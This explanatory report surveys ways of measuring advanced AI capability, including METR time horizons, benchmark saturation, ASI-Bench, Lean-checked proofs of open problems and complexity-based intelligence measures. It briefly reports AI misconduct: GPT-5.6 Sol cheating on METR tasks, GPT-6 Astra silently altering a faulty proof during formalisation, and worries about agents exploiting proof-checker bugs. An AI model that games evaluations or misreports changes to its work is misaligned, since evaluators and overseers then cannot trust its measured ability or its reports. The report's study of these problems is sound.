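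### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The system may finish them much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

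ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people *t* minutes. A more capable system has a higher *α*, and *β* determines how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is *t* = 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>. With *α* = 7 and *β* = 1, for example, the horizon is 128 minutes. If the tester wants 80% reliability instead, the left side becomes ln 4, or about 1.39, and the same system's horizon falls to 49 minutes.

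GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR published new measurements in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A time horizon of one working week is easier to understand than a score of 57%, but it is useful only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.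 Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well, at least for software.

The human timing data get worse as the tasks get longer. METR couldn't obtain valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used experts' estimates instead. In its enlarged task suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in its title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

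The errors can be large. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if the human times were all off by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend seems more trustworthy than any particular model's horizon.

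Cheating by the system can matter even more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and over 270 hours if as success. METR regarded neither figure as robust.

As a measure for ASI, a time horizon has the advantage over the AGI Score of having no built-in maximum, but it can extend only as far as the longest work that people complete. A task has a human time only if someone has finished it or an expert can sensibly estimate how long a person would need, so tasks that people can't do have none. METR has already had trouble measuring work that takes people a single day.

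### How a benchmark runs out

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported at the model's launch. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

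The score is strong evidence that Astra is very good at hard mathematics, but poor evidence of how good it is. To distinguish Astra from a stronger system, testers would need harder problems, and that works as long as the people who write the problems can also solve them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields, has the same limit by design, because it includes only questions whose answers experts already knew. No single person could come close to full marks, so a system that did would be superhuman in breadth, at least on exam questions. But it would only have matched the contributors' combined knowledge, and the stricter definitions of ASI require going well beyond that.

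The people who write answer keys also make mistakes, so a system that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. If 30 of the 1,000 answers in a key were wrong, that system would score 97%. A system that scored 99% would have to match some of the key's errors, most likely because the answers had leaked into its training data.

Errors in the answer key matter little while systems are weak. A key with 3% wrong answers hardly affects the score of a system that gets 30% of the questions wrong. But once a system's real error rate falls to 1%, about three quarters of its answers marked wrong are correct.

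Experts can find mistakes in an answer key by regrading the disputed answers, as long as they understand the subject. When a system is much better than its graders, it is harder to tell whether the system or the key is wrong, because the graders are less reliable than the system. Some answers are still easy to check, including many to unsolved problems in mathematics, but answers to ordinary exam questions may not be.

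### The comparison group that nobody can hire

Google DeepMind's main bar for ASI uses a human baseline of tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. Writing better questions won't make that baseline easier to measure, because even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 person-years per task.

A single task would also prove very little. Showing a failure rate below about 1% would take a sample of 300 tasks, which would require 3 million experts working at the same time for a decade. That is about a third of the roughly 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018.

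Even that allows for only one group per task, and one group may be lucky or badly led. METR typically has about four people attempt each of its tasks. Four groups per task would need 12 million experts, more than UNESCO's total. The results would also take ten years to arrive, and by then the tested system would be of little interest.

Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve in principle, whether through its most brilliant member or through a team of the ideal size. A group that somebody actually hired would fall short of this ideal by an unknown amount, so beating that group would not show that the system had passed the bar.

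At 2,000 working hours a year, this baseline of 100,000 person-years is 200 million hours, while METR's timings of people become scarce at eight hours.

### Ranking systems without people

Researchers can avoid human baselines by comparing AI systems only with each other, but different systems have taken different tests. Benchmark stitching links two tests through the systems that took both. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results show how much harder the second test is, so researchers can compare A with C.

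The method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to put pupils who sat different papers on one scale. In a common version, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>)

where *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a*<sub>*b*</sub> reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it.

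The Epoch Capabilities Index is the leading example. In Epoch AI's published table, GPT-5 scores exactly 150, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 153.06, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) 161.71, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162.48. Claude Fable 5's uncertainty range starts at 159.33, so Epoch can't be confident that it was better than GPT-5.5 Pro.

This solves part of the measurement problem, because the index can keep rising even when every system in it is better than every person, and it doesn't depend on any one benchmark staying unsaturated. But the numbers have no fixed meaning outside the index. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, so it makes no sense to say that Fable 5 is 8% more capable than GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the index to an outside scale such as human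 time, but that this also makes the result harder to interpret.

The index also has no value that marks the start of ASI. Epoch could add people to it by having them take the same benchmarks, which would show roughly where human level lies. This wouldn't show how far above human level a system must be to outperform 10,000 experts, because nobody has placed such a group on the index.

Stitching also needs some benchmarks that the best systems find hard. On a benchmark with *a*<sub>*b*</sub> = 1, raising a model's capability from the benchmark's difficulty to two units above it lifts the expected score from 50% to 88%, which is easy to detect. Raising it from four units above to six lifts the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, that second improvement can't be distinguished from noise. New systems therefore need new, harder benchmarks, and so far people have made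 most of them.

### A benchmark named after ASI

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) is an attempt to build a test for artificial superintelligence. It contains 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics and astronomy to medicine and robotics. Each project has a goal, a set of data and a list of outputs that a program can score. The new idea is to give the AI system the same project four times, with different amounts of human guidance.

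One of the projects concerns a physical system that changes over time in two dimensions. With full guidance, the AI gets the governing equation, a numerical method and a procedure for solving it. At the second level, it gets only the type of equation to look for and suitable methods. At the third, it gets only the observations and the goal, and must work out the rest. The fourth level adds plausible but irrelevant information.

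Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol on its highest setting was the strongest at the third level.

| Guidance | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| Goal and data, plus distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 |

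Most of the drop comes from taking away the detailed procedure. Taking away the method as well lowers the average score by only another 2.5 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better without it, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these systems are worse at turning a method into a working procedure than at choosing the method. A test with only one level of guidance couldn't have produced this useful finding.

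The scores also depend on the agent program that runs the model. Kimi K2.7 averaged 27.34 over the four levels with one program and 19.72 with another. All the results predate the release of GPT-6, so they may already understate what the best systems can do.

*ASI-Bench* is a reasonable test of how independently a system can do research, though its name suggests a test of superintelligence. The tasks came from more than 1,300 research ideas in existing scientific sources. Twenty-one researchers wrote the tasks that survived selection, and reviewers checked the science, reference results and scoring rules in five rounds. People could therefore formulate every task, obtain a reference result for it and mark it. A system that scored 100 would have done everything the reviewers knew how to ask for, which a good team of human specialists might also manage. The main results include no human baseline,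 so it isn't clear what people would score.

The labor involved gives some idea of how far this benchmark is from DeepMind's bar. Building all 60 tasks took more than 31,000 hours, or roughly 15 person-years. A group of 10,000 experts would spend more than 6,000 times as many person-hours on a single task. Zhou and colleagues write that no fixed benchmark can represent the full range of problems future systems will face, and they invite other scientists to contribute more.

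### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the "Evaluation Problem" and list it among the things that could slow progress from AGI to ASI. Developers improve their systems by measuring them, so if the measurements stop working, improvement may stall. Progress could also continue in the wrong direction. An automatic scorer mainly covers behaviour its designers expected, and a system under strong pressure to raise its score may find something they didn't, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

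They see two possible ways forward. One is to have AI systems produce the benchmarks, for instance with one system setting problems for another. The other is to use open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, that a system could keep advancing only if it had general ability. Feedback on such goals is rare and noisy, so these tests are slow.

The little evidence on the first idea isn't encouraging so far. In its November 2026 update, METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to judge them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgment, and developers find it harder to train systems for work that no program can check. Models may well get better at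 both, but people would then need a way to tell whether a benchmark designed by a stronger system was any good.

Automation might solve the problem of speed, since a machine can write questions faster than any committee, but it would not by itself solve the problem of generality. Superhuman scores on a thousand separate tasks still cover only a sample of possible tasks. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design a finite, practical benchmark that measures general superhuman intelligence rather than performance on isolated tasks.

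## Problems no person has solved but whose answers can be checked

Unsolved problems are attractive test questions for a very capable system. Everyone who has tried them has failed, so the tester doesn't need a human baseline, and a solution can't have leaked into the training data if nobody has one. The tester must still be able to recognise a correct answer, but for many problems this is far easier than finding one.

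### Why a weak checker can test a strong solver

At a meeting in New York in October 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole silently worked out 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 on a blackboard. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Finding the two factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone in the audience could check them in minutes.

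The gap between the work of multiplying and the work of factoring widens as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 150-digit numbers by the school method takes 150 × 150 = 22,500 single-digit multiplications. Recovering them from their 300-digit product by trying every possible factor up to its square root might take about 10<sup>150</sup> divisions. Better methods exist, but factoring such a number still takes vastly more work than multiplying.

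Computer scientists describe this kind of gap with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Does *N* have a factor greater than 1 and no greater than *k*?" qualifies, because the factor itself is the certificate. More exactly, there must be a checking program *V* such that

the answer to *x* is "yes" if and only if *V*(*x*, *w*) = 1 for some certificate *w*

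where the length of *w* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. It makes no difference to *V* whether *w* came from a lucky guess or from an ASI. Whether every question that is quick to check is also quick to answer is the P versus NP problem, and most computer scientists expect that the answer is no.

A problem in NP is guaranteed to have a short, checkable proof only when the answer is "yes". If a system finds a route through 1,000 cities that is shorter than 5,000 km, anyone can check it by adding up the distances. If the system reports that no such route exists, there may be no short proof that it is right.

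Interactive proofs, which date from the 1980s, let a weak checker test many claims of this second kind by asking questions. Suppose a powerful system claims that two large networks have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one network, shuffles its labels and asks the system which network it was. If the structures differ, a powerful enough system can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so the system can only guess and has less than one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

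In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker can, by questioning a system, verify its answer to any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. But the checker has to make random choices that the system can't predict and accept a small risk of error, and the question must have an exact mathematical form. The system also has to be able to work out the replies, which for the hardest of these questions might take more computing than any real machine could do.

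### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate if every step is explicit. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write such proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it.

Translating proofs into Lean used to be slow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, recalls that well-known translations needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. AI systems now do most of this work, so Lean has become a practical way to check proofs that AI systems write. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any such proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

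- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Human experts have to answer the first question, but they only need to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Programs can answer the second and third. For example, a comparison tool can detect when a dishonest or careless proof redefines a key term so that the theorem becomes trivial.

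In 2026, people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of doing the mathematics, after AI models got very good at finding such bugs (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers now recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

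A successful check applies to the theorem, not to any written explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead of (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model corrected the mistake without mentioning it, and Lean accepted the result. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on fluid flow. In one place, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. The theorem still holds, but the Lean check doesn't show that every step in the paper is correct.

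### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would stop making sense. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, the force must be smooth because the official version of the problem, which carries a $1 million prize, doesn't allow the awkward, artificial forces that mathematicians had sometimes used to make fluids behave oddly.

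According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

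OpenAI's staff helped with strategy. They told some groups of agents to prove that smooth motion always lasts and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff gave this solution to the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem and assigned more agents to it. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. This help probably made a good deal of difference, though none of it required knowing how to solve the problem.

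Credit for the result is in dispute. OpenAI began its work after hearing rumours that turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. With significant help from AI, the pair had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) traces their approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied all allegations about the origins of its proof. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

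The dispute matters for a test of ability because, if hints from unpublished work reached the model, the proof would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. But the pair's result at that point concerned the Euler equations, so it could not have supplied a complete solution for Navier–Stokes.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. The proof has a Lean version, so the check is as strong as in OpenAI's case. The AI's contribution is harder to isolate, because two experts used it to pursue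 a strategy that specialists already considered promising.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The lowest possible exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, and many researchers expected it to be 2. In autumn 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a trillion and *n*<sup>9/4</sup> is a billion, although constant factors can make such methods useless in practice.

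Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the two halves of the proof. The first, which OpenAI published on 2 October, shows that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Several mathematicians have since proved this in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives an explicit method. The second half, published on 24 November, shows that no method can do better. If a better one existed, it could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows.

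Lean matters more for the second half, which has to show that no better method exists by ruling out every possible one. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean code, which two checkers accepted.

The paper also contained a result that OpenAI overlooked. On the way to 9/4, the model proved that the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a question open since the 1970s, and that two outside mathematicians noticed it only after publication. Even when a proof checker can confirm a result, someone still has to recognize its importance.

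### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. His hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises the four-page note that Alpöge released with the claimed proof. The work lasted from 6 October to 16 November. The argument builds on a method that mathematicians had used to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search towards a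 setting where two ideas might work together. Alpöge, an expert, therefore had a large part in the discovery, but he admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes.

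The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passes all four of Buzzard's tests. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

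According to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis on 20 November, the day of Alpöge's release. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. It had no Lean version, and one specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Benchmarks made of open questions

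To measure how often a system solves open problems, a tester needs a list of them fixed in advance, because a single famous success can't show the success rate.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a list of maths problems whose answers nobody knew when Epoch collected them, unlike the problems in Epoch's Tier 4, which had known answers. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution, typically by testing whether some mathematical object has the required properties. Requiring such a program makes marking easy, but it favours problems that ask for an example over those that ask for a general proof.

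UQ, which a group led from Stanford University released in August 2025, is a set of 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites, on topics from mathematics to history. Many of the answers can't be checked automatically, so AI models screen them and human experts judge those that pass. At launch, the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and experts found that some of those answers were correct. That result doesn't cover any model released in 2026.

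OpenAI ran a much larger test of this kind and published the successes in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, or roughly 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. So the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

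The results cover a wide range of mathematics. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, includes a faster way to multiply whole numbers and a proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. But only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

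The published results of an earlier experiment with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, include all its failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried the system on 67 problems by May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

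### What a solved problem shows

A checked solution to an open problem shows that the system, with any help it had from people, solved something no person had solved. It doesn't show that people couldn't have solved it, because few may have tried. That is a serious possibility for an obscure question on a website, but hardly for the Riemann hypothesis.

The record of famous successes is also selective, because laboratories announce solutions more readily than failures. In September OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, which then included the Riemann hypothesis, and announced a solution to one. Anthropic did report a failure that August, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis without success, though it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it. Three months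 later Claude and Alpöge had a proof. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from Alpöge's guidance.

The amount of human help varies widely. In a report that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A fair comparison between systems would give each the same problem, computing budget and help, which none of the famous cases of 2026 did.

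The difficulty of an open problem is also unknown. Exam writers can judge how hard a question is because they have answered it, but an open problem may turn out to be easy, extremely hard or impossible as posed. Researchers spent decades trying to bring the matrix exponent down to 2, which was impossible. A score of 9% on 4,000 open problems is therefore hard to interpret, because nobody knows the highest achievable score. Even a solution may not settle how hard a problem was. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof massively, and if someone gets it down to 50 pages, the problem will look easier than it does now.

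The largest gap in these tests is that they cover only subjects where answers can be checked. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that programs can check answers in mathematics and run tests on code, but that many practical tasks have several acceptable outcomes whose quality depends on context or long-term consequences. Checking a new drug takes years of trials. For a change in foreign policy, there may never be a clear answer, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. People can still judge such work, with help from other AI systems if necessary, but with far less certainty than a proof checker provides.

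This gap probably makes AI systems look more capable than they are overall. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and Yang and colleagues explain that this is easiest in subjects where answers can be checked automatically. Systems should therefore be unusually good at the problems that make the best tests. If a system proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be weaker evidence about its political judgment than if it had been trained equally in mathematics and politics.

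### Whether enough solved problems would add up to ASI

Google DeepMind's main bar for ASI requires a system to beat a group that spent at least 100,000 person-years on a problem. Open problems can partly substitute for hiring such a group, because mathematicians have already spent time on them. But reaching 100,000 person-years on the Riemann hypothesis would have taken about 600 mathematicians working on nothing else for the 167 years since 1859. The actual total is almost certainly much lower, and the mathematicians who worked on it were not a coordinated team. Their failure makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that the hypothetical group would have failed too.

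Speed is easier to judge. DeepMind's standard allows an ASI about a year per problem, and the agents that solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem took less than four days.

One system also has to meet the bar on virtually all tasks. The results of 2026 come from several models working with different people, so they can't be combined as evidence that any one model is an ASI. OpenAI's October collection is better evidence of breadth because one model produced all of it, but it covers only mathematics and neighbouring subjects.

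Suppose that a future system, without human guidance, solved the leading open problem in each of 300 fields, including biology, engineering and economics. It would clearly be far better than any individual researcher and would meet some of the lower definitions of ASI. Whether it met the main bar would depend on how the problems were chosen. If testers had drawn them at random from a list published beforehand and counted every failure, 300 successes out of 300 would support a failure rate below about 1% on problems of that kind. If the 300 were only the successes a company chose to announce, the failure rate would be unknown.

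Even the random draw would cover only problems that people had thought to pose and knew how to check. Testers could widen the list by including problems whose answers take years to check, such as predicting the outcome of a ten-year drug trial before it starts. The test could then cover medicine and parts of economics, but testers would have to wait ten years for the score.

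## Mathematical measures that need no human comparison

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and ordinary exams only include questions that people can answer. Some researchers therefore try to calculate a task's difficulty from the task itself, using the mathematics of computer programs. A scale built this way needs no human baseline and has no obvious upper limit.

### The shortest program

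A very short program, such as "print 01 500 times", can produce a string of 1,000 binary digits that repeats "01". A string that records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly contains no pattern that would allow a much shorter program, so a program that produces it has to list the tosses and will be about 1,000 bits long.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Most strings, like a typical record of coin tosses, cannot be compressed much. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

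A string can also look random and still be simple. The binary digits of π show no statistical pattern, so a zip program can barely compress them, yet a short program can calculate any number of them.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program written for one language will run in another if someone adds a translator. The translator's length hardly matters for a string of a billion digits, but it may be much greater than the length of a twenty-digit string.

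A worse problem is that no program can calculate *K* for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a string, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Researchers can find shorter programs for a string, but they usually can't tell when they have found the shortest.

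### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity to define intelligence. Their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

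Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a board game. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could run. *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in *μ*, up to a fixed maximum. *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that runs the environment, so the weight 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

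Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments and no way to average over them equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is the most likely. Agents that apply this principle score higher under their weighting.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This maximises its score because the score is the same weighted average of expected reward. A specialist could still beat AIXI at a particular game, since AIXI would first have to learn the rules.

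The definition therefore sets an upper limit on intelligence, but nobody can build AIXI or calculate a real system's score. The sum has infinitely many terms, the weights depend on *K*, which cannot be computed, and AIXI would have to run programs that never finish. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments, with a computable substitute for *K*. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, tried prototypes of such a test on people and on Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm.

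Hernández-Orallo (2026) objects in *Artificiality's First Exam* that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the score, which would be a problem even if someone could compute the weights. An accurate simulation of a hospital might need a program of many millions of bits, so its weight would be practically zero. Two agents that differed only in how well they ran hospitals would then have practically the same score, even though the stricter definitions of ASI are mostly about tasks of that kind.

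### Adding the running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that also counts how long a program takes. Levin complexity is

*Kt*(*x*) = min<sub>*p*</sub> {*ℓ*(*p*) + log<sub>2</sub> *τ*(*p*)}

where *p* ranges over the programs that produce *x*, *ℓ*(*p*) is the program's length in bits and *τ*(*p*) is the number of steps it runs for.

This sum, *Kt*, measures how hard it is to find an explanation by systematic search, and each extra bit doubles the search time. Suppose a computer runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps will then finish within about 2<sup>20</sup> × 1,000 steps, or roughly a billion. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, which is the 20 bits of length plus 10 for the running time.

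Unlike *K*, *Kt* is computable. A program that stores *x* and prints it sets an upper limit on *Kt*, and only a finite number of programs are short and fast enough to give a lower value. For all but very short strings, though, checking all those programs would usually take far too long.

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado based an intelligence test, the C-test, on *Kt*. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, but they measured each question's difficulty from the programs that generate the series rather than from how many people get it right.

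The C-test accepts a series only if one continuation is clearly more defensible than the rest. Hernández-Orallo calls such a series "unquestionable", meaning that no rival rule of similar complexity leads to a different answer. The series *a, b, c, a* qualifies because every short program that fits it continues with *b*. The series *a, b, b, c, c* doesn't qualify, because the rule "write the *n*th letter *n* times" gives *c*, the rule "one *a*, then every letter twice" gives *d*, and neither rule is much simpler than the other.

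In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of only one formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. That test's reference machine, however, was a very simple computer with no knowledge of the world. On such a machine the days of the week are seven arbitrary strings, so a question based on them looks much harder than it is.

### SuperARC

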